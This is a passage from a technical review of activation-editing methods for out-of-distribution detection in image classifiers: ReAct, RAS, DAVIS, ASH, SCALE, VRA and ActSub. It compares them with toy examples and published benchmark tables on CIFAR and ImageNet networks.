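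The CIFAR gains also carried over poorly to DenseNet-101 networks. Xu and colleagues found that detection performance fell by 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 and 2.6 for CIFAR-100, while Zhao and colleagues found large drops for CIFAR-10. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) reports almost no significant gains from clipping at the 90th percentile in classifiers of brain signals.

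### Other scores and earlier layers

ReAct only changes the logits, so it also works with MSP and ODIN. Sun and colleagues tested all three scores on the same networks. The figures are average FPR95, in per cent.

| Score | CIFAR-10: alone | CIFAR-10: with ReAct | CIFAR-100: alone | CIFAR-100: with ReAct | ImageNet: alone | ImageNet: with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.71 | 53.81 | 80.72 | 75.45 | 66.95 | 58.28 |
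| ODIN | 31.10 | 28.81 | 66.21 | 59.91 | 56.48 | 44.10 |
| Energy | 35.60 | 32.91 | 71.93 | 59.61 | 58.41 | 31.43 |

Clipping improves every score on all three ID datasets. On ImageNet, the energy score gains 27 points and MSP gains fewer than nine. One would expect this gap if clipping lowers the overall level of the logits for OOD images, because only the energy score depends on that level. But MSP also improves, so clipping must change the differences between logits too, as it did for B and D.

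Energy with ReAct is the best combination on ImageNet and, by a small margin, on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, ODIN does better even without clipping. Sun and colleagues still prefer energy because, unlike ODIN, it has no settings of its own to tune.

They also tried clipping after each of the ResNet's four blocks of layers and found that clipping the penultimate activations worked best. The average FPR95 percentages with the energy score were as follows.

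| Where ReAct clips | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 71.93 | 58.41 |
| First block | 90.86 | 84.83 |
| Second block | 84.12 | 76.25 |
| Third block | 73.40 | 63.87 |
| Fourth block (penultimate activations) | 59.61 | 31.43 |

Clipping anywhere before the last block does worse than not clipping at all. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which familiar and unfamiliar pictures share, so both groups produce similar activations there. Features tied to a picture's meaning appear only in the later layers, where the two groups differ more.

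That explains why early clipping would bring no benefit, but not why it does so much harm. A likely reason is that clipping an early layer changes the input to every later layer. Those layers were not trained on capped values, so the final features of familiar pictures can change unpredictably. After the penultimate layer, only the linear map to the logits remains, so clipping there removes exactly what the excess activation contributed to the logits.

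## Do unfamiliar inputs really produce unusually high activations?

GradNorm and ReAct seem to rest on opposite assumptions about penultimate activations. GradNorm multiplies its score by their sum, so it works best when in-distribution inputs have the larger sum. ReAct clips high activations on the assumption that out-of-distribution inputs have more of them. GradNorm's main results come from a ResNetv2-101 and ReAct's from a ResNet-50, so each assumption may hold only on its own network. Both could also hold on the same network, because a vector can have a small sum and still contain some high values.

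### A lower total with a higher peak

In the small network, the familiar input A has features (1, 1, 1, 0). Suppose an unfamiliar input E has features (0, 0, 0, 2.5). E's activations have a smaller sum than A's (2.5 versus 3), but E's largest activation is 2.5 times A's largest. GradNorm ranks them correctly, scoring A at 3.46 and E at 2.63. Clipping at c = 1 also helps, because it lowers E's energy score from 2.65 to 1.55 and leaves A's at 3.09.

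Huang and colleagues' comparison of norms gives some evidence that unfamiliar inputs produce unusually high activations on the ResNetv2-101. The L∞ norm of the gradient equals the largest slope times the largest activation, and with 1,000 classes the largest slope is practically the MSP. MSP alone had an average AUROC of 79.3% on that network, and multiplying it by the largest activation lowered this to 74.3%. Igoe and colleagues instead multiplied MSP by the sum of the activations, which raised the average to 82.1% on the same network and OOD sets. The drop with the largest activation could mean that this activation was higher for OOD inputs, or only that it varies too much to be useful.

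*DAVIS* compares these methods on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the type of network used in ReAct, with the four usual OOD sets and a fifth set of photographs. The average FPR95 was 59.1% for energy, 40.7% for GradNorm and 34.6% for ReAct. GradNorm's assumption therefore doesn't seem to hurt detection on a network where clipping also works well, although GradNorm's output factor V may account for some of its improvement over energy. Most of the network's features also had a higher average activation for ImageNet pictures than for Textures. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' observation, because that observation concerned a few features with extreme values.

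### What batch normalisation explains

Sun and colleagues suggest that the extreme values come from batch normalisation, a step in many networks that keeps each unit's values on a common scale. During training, the network records the mean m and variance v of each unit's values on ID images. In use, it converts a new value z to

z′ = γ (z − m) / √(v + ε) + β

Training also sets γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ID images, with γ = 1 and β = 0. If its values average 4 on some OOD set, the normalised values also average 4, which is four ID standard deviations above the ID mean. If another unit with the same ID statistics averages 0 on the OOD set, its normalised average is −4, and a ReLU then sets most of its values to zero. Mismatched statistics can therefore make a few units' activations very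 high and others mostly zero, which would produce a high peak without a high total.

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues recomputed the means and variances on a batch of OOD images before scoring those images. The unusual activations disappeared, and detection improved greatly. They call this an oracle because it requires knowing which images are OOD. The AUROC figures are percentages for the ImageNet ResNet-50.

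| OOD set | No clipping | ReAct | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 96.22 | 99.59 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 94.20 | 99.09 |
| Places | 82.86 | 91.58 | 98.32 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 89.80 | 91.43 |

(The published table has the SUN and Places headings the other way round, but its ReAct and energy figures match the main results only in this order.)

ReAct achieves 56% to 70% of the oracle's improvement, depending on the OOD set. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the oracle is an upper bound on ReAct's performance, although Sun and colleagues describe it as one. The oracle isn't a limit on detection in general either. In the *DAVIS* experiments, the nearest-neighbour score KNN reached 96.1% on Textures with a ResNet-50, using features computed with the ordinary ID statistics.

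The oracle also gives the detector an unfair advantage. ID and OOD images pass through differently normalised networks, so their scores can differ for reasons unrelated to extreme activations. Normalising a set of similar images by their own statistics removes much of what they have in common, including features that identify their class, so the energy score might fall even for familiar images. Recomputing the statistics on ID images from a few related classes would test this. If their scores also fell, the oracle's high AUROC would be weak evidence that the score measures unfamiliarity.

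A more basic problem with batch normalisation as a cause is that m, v, γ and β are all constants once training ends, so the step only multiplies each unit's value by one number and adds another. One could build both numbers into the preceding layer's weights and get the same outputs without normalisation. The mismatch describes how a difference in the raw values becomes a large activation, but not why the raw values differ.

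Sun and colleagues' own results support this objection, because clipping still helped on ImageNet networks that used weight normalisation or group normalisation. Neither method can apply ID statistics to an OOD image. Weight normalisation rescales a unit's weights and stores no statistics about its activations, and group normalisation computes the mean and variance from the input itself, separately for each group of units.

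| Normalisation | Average FPR95: no clipping | ReAct | Average AUROC: no clipping | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 50.34 | 26.80 | 87.62 | 93.76 |
| Group | 66.28 | 51.58 | 85.38 | 87.48 |

Plots of the activations with weight normalisation also show the same uneven pattern on iNaturalist. The gain is smaller with group normalisation, and the AUROC on Textures fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. Stored statistics may therefore make the problem worse, but high activations can occur without them.

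A simpler explanation is that training controls the activations only on training images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* notes that the usual training loss pushes their features to be large, because the logits are weighted sums of those features. This tends to give familiar inputs a large total activation. But training doesn't prevent unseen images from activating the network's filters, and people can construct unrecognisable images that activate them strongly.

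Müller and Hein found that some unfamiliar inputs, such as black or single-colour images, often produce small activations. They also found that many OOD photographs had fairly small feature norms on SwinV2-B, a vision transformer. Clipping changes these activations little because few are high enough to be clipped. A score based on total activation could detect these inputs, but it would also tend to reject familiar images from classes with small norms, since the typical feature norm on SwinV2-B differed greatly between known classes.

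### Comparing peaks within each picture

The plots that motivated ReAct show each unit's activation averaged over a whole dataset, so they cannot establish that individual OOD pictures have higher peaks. Suppose there are three units, and each picture produces an activation of 3 in one unit and 0 in the others. If three ID pictures each activate a different unit and three OOD pictures all activate the same one, the unit averages are (1, 1, 1) for the ID pictures and (3, 0, 0) for the OOD pictures, even though every picture has the same peak. ImageNet has a thousand classes and the iNaturalist test set has only 110 classes of plants, so some of the unevenness in the plots could arise this way.

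The RAS method in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) avoids this problem by sorting the penultimate-layer activations within each ID picture before averaging. It then averages the largest values over all pictures, the second-largest values, and so on, which gives a typical ID profile with one value per rank.

For a new input, RAS replaces the largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second-largest with the second-largest, and so on. For example, with the profile (1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1), the features (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 2.4) become (0.1, 0.9, 0.6, 1.2). The network then computes its logits and energy score from the new features.

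After this replacement, every input has the same largest activation, the same sum and the same feature norm. The energy score can differ between inputs only because their features rank in a different order. RAS discards both the peaks that ReAct reduces and the sum that GradNorm uses, yet it improved the average AUROC of the energy score in all four main tests. Much of the information useful for detection must therefore be in which features respond most strongly.

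The sorted profiles show that OOD inputs don't always produce unusually high activations. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the highest activations were higher for OOD pictures than for ID pictures, and the lowest were lower. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the pattern was reversed. Compared with input A, input E resembles the ImageNet pattern. Input C, with the features (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), resembles the CIFAR-10 pattern, because its highest activation is below A's and its lowest is above A's. Clipping at 1 cannot reduce C's score because its features are all below 1, which may be why ReAct helped so little on CIFAR-10.

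Like the CIFAR-10 network, two more ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, had lower OOD peaks on average. Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the direction of the difference depends more on the model than on the dataset. The network trained on the ImageNet subset is the best evidence, since its training images come from the same collection as the ResNet-50's. But the two ImageNet networks also differ in the number of classes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

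High activations may also differ in stability. Guglielmo and Masana describe a finding from AdaSCALE, another 2026 method, that a small change to the picture alters the highest activations far more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. A detector could use this difference even if the activations were equally high for both, but measuring it requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for each picture.

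### Lowering high activations and raising low ones

If unusually high activations were the only problem, raising low activations should not improve detection. Guglielmo and Masana tested this with two partial versions of RAS, one that only lowers activations above the profile value for their rank and one that only raises activations below it. The table shows the change in the energy score's AUROC, in percentage points, averaged over the OOD sets.

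| ID data and network | Lower high values | Raise low values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

On ImageNet, raising low activations improved detection slightly more than lowering high ones, even though OOD pictures have higher peaks than ID pictures in that network. Lowering high activations also helped on CIFAR-10, where ID pictures have the higher peaks. Both results are unexpected if the edits improve detection simply by removing abnormal OOD activations.

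The CIFAR-10 row is also the only one where the full method does clearly worse than one of its halves. The row's average is small, but the results differ widely between OOD sets, with a gain of 2.7 points on textures and a loss of 3.0 on house numbers.

Guglielmo and Masana attribute the improvements mainly to narrower distributions of scores, which can be checked against their figures for the ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives the mean energy score, with the standard deviation in brackets. The OOD columns show averages over the five OOD sets.

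| Edit | ID score | OOD score | Difference between means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.16 (4.38) | 12.31 (2.48) | 4.85 |
| Lower high values | 16.16 (3.29) | 11.85 (1.96) | 4.31 |
| Raise low values | 17.94 (4.03) | 13.00 (2.20) | 4.94 |
| Both | 16.94 (3.12) | 12.55 (1.87) | 4.39 |

The full method reduces the difference between the ID and OOD means by about 9%, but it reduces the ID standard deviation by 29% and the OOD standard deviation by 25%. The two groups therefore overlap less even though their means are closer together. This fits the earlier argument in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* that truncation helps by reducing variance.

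The second row does not fit well with Sun and colleagues' explanation of ReAct, which holds that lowering high activations reduces OOD scores more than ID scores. The ID mean fell by 0.99 and the OOD mean by 0.47, and the mean for each of the five OOD sets fell by less than the ID mean. This may be because an ID picture's high activations carry large positive weights for its class, so reducing them lowers its top logit more. The larger ID drop does little harm if it mostly affects pictures whose scores are already far above the threshold.

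This doesn't refute the explanation for ReAct. RAS compares each activation with the average for its rank, while ReAct applies one limit to all activations and changes only those above it. The OOD sets also differ from those in the 2021 test. Measuring the same means and standard deviations with ReAct would show which effect matters more for that method.

### Peaks that disappear when the network averages

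*DAVIS* treats high activations as a sign of familiarity, which looks like the opposite of ReAct, but it measures them at an earlier point. The last block of a convolutional network produces a grid of activations for each feature, showing how strongly the feature responds at each position in the picture. The network then averages each grid to get one entry of the feature vector h. ReAct clips these averages, while DAVIS uses information from the grids that is lost in the averaging.

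The method has two versions. One replaces each average μ with the largest value in the grid. The other adds a multiple of the grid's standard deviation σ:

h_i = μ_i + γ σ_i

Here γ is a constant chosen for the type of network, unrelated to the γ of batch normalisation. The final layer then computes logits from the new features as usual. The researchers chose γ using ID pictures with added noise in place of real OOD pictures. They used 3 for the CIFAR networks, 0.5 for older ImageNet networks such as ResNet-50, and 2 for newer ones.

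A feature can have a high peak in its grid and a low average, or the reverse. Suppose a familiar object activates a feature at one of four positions, giving the grid (4, 0, 0, 0), while a repeating texture activates it moderately everywhere, giving (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5).

| Grid | Average | ReAct, c = 1 | Largest value | μ + 0.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object: (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.87 |
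| Unfamiliar texture: (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The texture has the higher average, and ReAct removes this difference. Both versions of DAVIS give the familiar object the higher value. The methods can therefore be combined by clipping the DAVIS features after computing them, but the limit c would need recalculating because both versions generally produce larger features than plain averaging.

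In most features of the ImageNet ResNet-50, the average, maximum and standard deviation were all higher for ImageNet pictures than for Textures. The paper also proves that a larger difference in the features leads to a larger difference in the logits, but the proof relies on ReAct's doubtful assumption that the weight sums are positive, so the detection results are better evidence.

Those results suggest that how much the maximum helps depends on the network. With DICE, which computes the logits from a subset of the weights, using the maximum cut the average FPR95 from 30.9% to 10.5% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 56.9% to 33.4%. The test on the ImageNet ResNet-50 instead combined DAVIS with SCALE, which multiplies all of an input's activations by a common factor. There, using the maximum raised FPR95 slightly, from 24.8% to 25.1%, while the version with the standard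 deviation lowered it to 22.8%.

This matches the direction of Guglielmo and Masana's profiles. The maximum helps most on the type of network where ID pictures have higher peaks than OOD pictures after averaging, and hardly matters where OOD pictures have the higher peaks. The match is only suggestive because the two papers used different OOD sets and the score paired with DAVIS changed along with the network.

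### What clipping would do to GradNorm

If OOD inputs can have lower totals and higher peaks at once, clipping might improve GradNorm as well as the energy score. One would clip the features, recompute the probabilities and then apply the usual formula. At T = 1, the score becomes

S_clipped = 2 · Σ_i min(h_i, c) · TV

where TV now comes from the new probabilities. On the small network with c = 1, the results are as follows.

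| Input | Sum of features: before | After | GradNorm: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3.46 | 0.49 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 3.46 | 0.49 |
| E | 2.5 | 1 | 2.63 | 0.49 |

Input A tied with B and D before clipping and now ranks clearly above every unfamiliar input. Clipping lowers both factors for B, D and E because it removes part of the total activation and makes the prediction less confident.

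Clipping could make GradNorm worse on a network like the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. If ID inputs have higher peak activations, clipping lowers their total activation more than that of OOD inputs, which reduces the difference GradNorm depends on. Whether clipping helps should therefore depend on the network, even more for GradNorm than for the energy score, because GradNorm uses the total directly.

Igoe and colleagues' experiment with feature norms comes close to a test on the ResNetv2-101. Energy worked better with the L0.3 norm, which gives high activations less influence, than with the L1 norm. This suggests that reducing the effect of high activations on the total can help on GradNorm's own network. But they chose the exponent on the test sets, and they changed only the feature norm, while clipping would also change the prediction.

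*DAVIS* lists GradNorm among the scores that can use its edited features, so combining such edits with GradNorm is straightforward. RAS would be a poor choice because it gives every input the same sum of activations, so GradNorm would rank inputs by the output factor V alone.

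## Is it better to clip high activations, prune low ones or rescale them all?

ReAct (2021) lowers a picture's highest activations and leaves the rest unchanged. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, which deletes most of a picture's activations, lowest first, and usually enlarges the ones it keeps. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCALE, which multiplies all of a picture's activations by the same factor. SCALE works best of the three on an ImageNet ResNet-50, but on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 it does worse than leaving the activations unedited.

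### The same ten activations under each edit

ASH has one setting, a pruning percentile p. For each picture, it finds the value below which p per cent of that picture's own activations lie, and sets everything below it to zero. The simplest version, ASH-P, stops there. ASH-B gives every remaining activation the same value, which is the sum of all the original activations divided by the number kept. ASH-S multiplies each remaining activation by exp(r), where

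r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations kept)

SCALE computes the same r but multiplies every activation by exp(r), including the low ones. This keeps the logits in the same order, apart from the effect of the bias, so the predicted class rarely changes.

Suppose a picture produces the activations (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2). They add up to 6, and the largest three add up to 4. Keeping those three gives r = 6/4 = 1.5 and a factor of exp(1.5) = 4.48.

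| Edit | Activations afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2 | 6 |
| ReAct, c = 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| ASH-P | seven zeros, then 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| ASH-B | seven zeros, then 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| ASH-S | seven zeros, then 4.48, 4.48, 8.96 | 17.9 |
| SCALE | 0.45, 0.45, 0.90, 0.90, 1.79, 2.24, 2.24, 4.48, 4.48, 8.96 | 26.9 |

Unlike ReAct, ASH and SCALE work from the picture alone once someone has chosen p.

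### Results on the 2021 ImageNet test

All the edits below use the same ResNet-50 and the energy score. The figures are FPR95, in per cent.

| Edit | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| ASH-P | 44.57 | 52.88 | 61.79 | 42.06 | 50.32 |
| ASH-B | 14.21 | 22.08 | 33.45 | 21.17 | 22.73 |
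| ASH-S | 11.49 | 27.98 | 39.78 | 11.93 | 22.80 |
| SCALE | 9.50 | 23.27 | 34.51 | 12.93 | 20.05 |

Pruning alone helps a little. The versions that also change the size of the remaining activations accept less than a quarter of the OOD pictures, well below ReAct's 31%. This improvement comes mostly from Textures, where ReAct was weak, and partly from the plant pictures. On the outdoor scenes of SUN and Places, SCALE does about as well as ReAct, and ASH-S does worse.

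ASH also worked where clipping had barely helped. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-101, ReAct's average FPR95 was 26.45%, almost the same as the energy score's 26.55%, while ASH-S reached 15.05% and SCALE 12.57%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 68.45% for energy, 62.27% for ReAct, 41.40% for ASH-S and 38.99% for SCALE.

The best version of ASH depends on the network. On an ImageNet VGG-16, an older convolutional network, ASH-S with p = 90 only lowered FPR95 from 54.33% to 52.09%, while ASH-B with p = 65 lowered it to 32.20%. With the same settings on a DenseNet-121, ASH-S did better, at 30.30% compared with 47.08% for ASH-B. Djurisic and colleagues report the settings that performed best on ImageNet, so their margins are probably slightly overstated.

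### Which part of ASH does the work

In one experiment, Djurisic and colleagues pruned 65% of the activations and replaced each remaining one with a random number between 0 and 10. The average FPR95 was 45.37%, still better than that of the energy score on the unedited features.

About 717 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features remain after the pruning. Over that many features the random sizes largely average out, so the logits depend mostly on which features remain. With 90% pruned, only about 205 remain and the noise matters more. The FPR95 was then 59.35%, slightly worse than with the unedited energy score, although the AUROC was still higher. Guglielmo and Masana's RAS method is further evidence that the exact sizes matter less, since it keeps only the ranking of the features and still improves detection.

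Random values discard the total activation as well as the individual sizes. ASH-B keeps the total. If U is the sum of the original activations, then without a bias the logit for class k becomes

f̄_k = U · (average of W_ki over the features kept)

For a confident prediction, the energy score is close to the largest logit, so it is roughly the feature norm multiplied by an average weight. GradNorm is also the feature norm multiplied by a measure of the prediction. ASH-B's FPR95 is half that of the random version at the same pruning level, so the total activation probably contributes a good deal, though some of the difference must come from the noise the random version adds.

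Another pair of results isolates the effect of the high peaks. Djurisic and colleagues tried ASH-S with the plain factor r instead of exp(r). In the ten-feature example, this gives 1.5, 1.5 and 3, a total of 6, which ASH-B spreads evenly over the same three features. At equal p, the two variants therefore differ only in whether the largest activations stay larger than the others. With p = 90, FPR95 was 36.72% for ASH-S with the plain factor and 27.58% for ASH-B. Flattening the peaks therefore helps even within the top tenth of the activations, as one would expect from ReAct. ASH-S with exp(r) reaches 22.80% without flattening anything, so the exponential factor must make up for the peaks in some other way.

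The threshold also has to be computed from each picture's own activations. Using a single threshold, computed from the training data, for all pictures raised the FPR95 of ASH-S from 22.80% to 54.74%. In the example with ten activations, a fixed threshold of 0.9 keeps the largest three, as before. If another picture produces the same activations at half the size, only its largest value, now 1, passes the threshold, so r rises to 3/1 and the factor to 20.1. A fixed threshold would therefore give the largest boost to pictures with weak activations, which are often unfamiliar, and this may explain the increase in FPR95.

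Adding ReAct's clipping to ASH-S gave an FPR95 of 24.88%, two percentage points worse than ASH-S alone, so the two methods may rely on the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Djurisic and colleagues did not settle what that difference is. They suggested that large networks produce redundant features and that pruning removes the redundancy, and they published an open call for better explanations.

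### What the factor r measures

The ratio r depends on how evenly an image's activation is spread across the features. If only one feature is active, r is 1. If ten features are equally active and the method keeps three, r is 10/3. Doubling every activation doesn't change r.

Suppose each method keeps two of the small network's four activations, choosing the earlier feature in a tie. Input A is the familiar one, B has a single extreme activation, and C has only weak activations. The table gives their energy scores.

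| Input | r | No edit | ReAct, c = 1 | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 2.24 | 8.96 | 13.45 |
| B: (0, 0, 0, 3) | 1 | 3.09 | 1.55 | 3.09 | 8.16 | 8.16 |
| C: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.55 | 7.39 | 11.08 |

SCALE and ReAct both separate A from B. ReAct lowers B's score because B's activation is concentrated, while SCALE raises A's score because A's activation is spread out. Pruning alone goes wrong here because it removes a third of A's activation and none of B's. SCALE works less well on C, an unfamiliar input that gets the largest scaling factor because its activations are so even. C still ranks below A, but its score rises from 63% of A's to 82%.

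### SCALE's proposition

Scaling therefore helps only if ID pictures spread their activation more evenly than OOD pictures. Xu, Chen and colleagues examine this condition with a probability model much like the one for ReAct. They assume that activations are normally distributed and cut off at zero, with a separate mean μ and standard deviation σ for ID and OOD pictures. Their proposition is that if the ratio γ = μ/σ is higher for ID pictures, then for some range of percentiles the highest activations make up a smaller share of the total in ID pictures than in OOD pictures. Since r is one divided by that share, ID pictures then get the larger factor.

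With p written as a fraction, and z as the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, the share is

share = (1 − p) (γ + C) / (γ Φ(γ) + φ(γ))

C = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

The published proof drops one term of this expression and approximates another, but differentiating the exact formula gives a stronger result. The slope with respect to γ has the same sign as φ(γ) − C Φ(γ), which is negative whenever z > −γ, or equivalently, whenever the pruning threshold is above zero. Within the model, the group with the higher γ therefore has the smaller share at every percentile that removes more than the zero activations.

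The values used earlier to illustrate ReAct meet the condition. ID activations had μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so γ = 1, and OOD activations had σ = 1, so γ = 0.5. At p = 0.85, r is 2.83 for ID pictures and 2.26 for OOD pictures, which gives scaling factors of 16.9 and 9.6. The average ID activation rises from 0.54 to 9.2 and the average OOD activation from 0.70 to 6.7. Scaling therefore makes the ID average well above the OOD average, whereas clipping at 1 only made them equal, at 0.50.

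Xu, Chen and colleagues also conclude that pruning harms detection, because it removes a larger share of the activation from ID images than from OOD ones. This argument is weaker than the one for scaling. Scaling multiplies every logit, apart from the bias, by exp(r), so its effect on the score is clear. The effect of pruning depends on the weights attached to the features it removes, and their analysis doesn't include those weights.

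The experiments conflict on whether pruning helps. In their own test, AUROC fell steadily as pruning increased. Yet ASH-P beat the unedited energy score in the 2021 ImageNet test, and Guglielmo and Masana also found a gain on ImageNet, from 84.03% to 85.44% AUROC. SCALE does slightly better than ASH-S on the ResNet-50. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, FPR95 was 59.76% with SCALE and 62.03% with ASH-S. On the far-OOD sets, the two were almost equal, at 16.53% and 16.86%.

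Performance also drops if p is too high. Xu, Chen and colleagues found the best results at 85%. They suggest that performance declines beyond this because very few activations remain above the threshold, which makes r unreliable. This is more plausible than their other explanation, that C becomes smaller, which cannot be right because C increases with p all the way to 1.

The evidence for the normal distribution is also weak. Chi-squared tests on each picture's activations had reported average p-values between 0.08 and 0.30. These are all above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but failing to reject a normal distribution does not confirm it.

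### The condition fails on most of the standard networks

Guglielmo and Masana measured μ/σ in the four main OpenOOD setups and found that it was higher for OOD pictures in three of them. These three setups were presumably the ones that used ResNet-18 networks, where activation was spread more evenly in OOD pictures than in ID pictures, as it is in C compared with A. In the setups where the condition failed, the highest activations also made up a larger share of the total in ID pictures for most values of p, as the formula predicts.

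According to the proposition, scaling should then harm detection and pruning should help. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with each method's settings tuned on separate OOD data.

| Edit | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 |
| ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 88.13 | 87.15 |
| ASH-P | 89.47 | 80.34 | 88.02 | 85.44 |
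| ASH-S | 82.90 | 81.52 | 90.51 | 89.68 |
| SCALE | 85.18 | 81.29 | 90.29 | 90.42 |

On CIFAR-10, scaling harms detection, and pruning does much better than scaling but no better than leaving the activations unedited. In the other three setups, SCALE improves on the unedited score, even though the condition failed in at least two of them. SCALE also beats ASH-P in those two. Scaling can therefore work when the condition fails, and the proposition explains less of SCALE's success than it seemed to.

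The theory compares averages, but the score multiplies each picture's logits by that picture's own factor. The score therefore also depends on whether pictures with large logits tend to have a large r. If two groups had the same average r but this tendency were stronger in one of them, their scores could still move apart. Neither paper measures this tendency.

AdaSCALE (2026) perturbs each picture to see how its highest activations respond, then uses the result to choose a percentile for that picture. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report an FPR95 of 29.95% for AdaSCALE and 34.02% for SCALE. On CIFAR-10, however, both versions of AdaSCALE had a lower AUROC than the unedited score.

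### Deriving the shape of the edit

ASH and SCALE change each activation based on all of the input's activations. Other researchers keep ReAct's simpler form, which applies one fixed function to every activation, and look for the best function.

In variational rectified activation (VRA), Xu, Lian and colleagues look for the function that pushes the ID and OOD averages furthest apart while changing the features as little as possible. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, give the resulting rule. Activations below a lower limit become zero, those between the limits rise by a constant, and those above an upper limit drop to that limit. With limits of 0.15 and 1 and a constant of 0.1, the ten activations become (0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 1, 1, 1).

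VRA thus combines clipping with pruning. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) lists an average FPR95 of 25.49% for VRA on the 2021 ImageNet test, about six points below ReAct's. As with ASH-S, the scene datasets do not benefit. VRA lowers FPR95 from ReAct's 47.30% to 21.47% on Textures, but its FPR95 is three to four points higher than ReAct's on SUN and Places. In *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026), VRA's gain over ReAct was about four points on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and less than 0.1 points on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

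Deleting low activations helps VRA, although raising them helped RAS on the same kind of network. Both edits replace small values that vary from picture to picture with more uniform ones, so they may be removing the same noise. That would fit the narrower score distributions that Guglielmo and Masana found, but nobody has compared the two edits directly.

The information-theoretic framework of Mondal and colleagues, which produced a ReAct-like curve from normally distributed activations, also covers VRA. It minimises

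L = −D(ID, OOD) + α [ I(edited; original) − β I(edited; label) ]

D is a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the edited ID and OOD activations. I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and the label marks the input as ID or OOD. The constants α and β set how strongly the method compresses the features and how much weight it gives to information about the label. If the OOD activations follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, the best curve resembles VRA's.

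Since nobody knows the OOD distribution in advance, Mondal and colleagues propose an adjustable curve that can approximate all of these solutions. It has three straight segments, set by seven numbers. A flat last segment gives ReAct's cap, and a flat first segment at zero gives VRA's pruning. They report that it outperformed the existing shaping functions on standard benchmarks. It cannot reproduce SCALE, because a fixed curve maps an activation of 1 to the same value in every picture.

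Tuning seven numbers also requires data, and Mondal and Sundaramoorthi warn that a more flexible curve can overfit. They applied these methods to radio signals, where the classes are known transmitters and the OOD inputs come from unknown ones. Detectors they tuned without real OOD signals performed about as well as competing detectors tuned on such signals.

### ActSub: separating the features by their effect on the logits

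The edits so far treat features as high or low without asking what the final layer does with them. ActSub, by Zöngür and colleagues, starts from the final layer. It applies singular value decomposition to the weights:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

(U is a matrix here, not the feature norm.) The columns of V are perpendicular directions in feature space, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly each direction affects the logits. ActSub projects h onto the strongest directions to get a "decisive" part, and onto the rest to get an "insignificant" part. It sets the boundary so that the two parts have about the same average length on training images.

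In a ResNet-50, at least 1,048 of the 2,048 directions have no effect on the logits, because there are only 1,000 classes. The weakest direction with any effect was almost exactly the one that raises all the logits equally. This is expected if weight decay drives each feature's total weight over the classes to zero, as *Transformative or Conservative?* proves for the optimum.

ActSub computes one score from each part. It applies SCALE to the decisive part and takes the energy score. For the insignificant part, it finds the most similar insignificant parts in a random tenth of the training pictures and computes

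similarity score = −log(1 − average cosine similarity)

The final score is the energy score multiplied by a power of the similarity score. A validation set determines the exponent.

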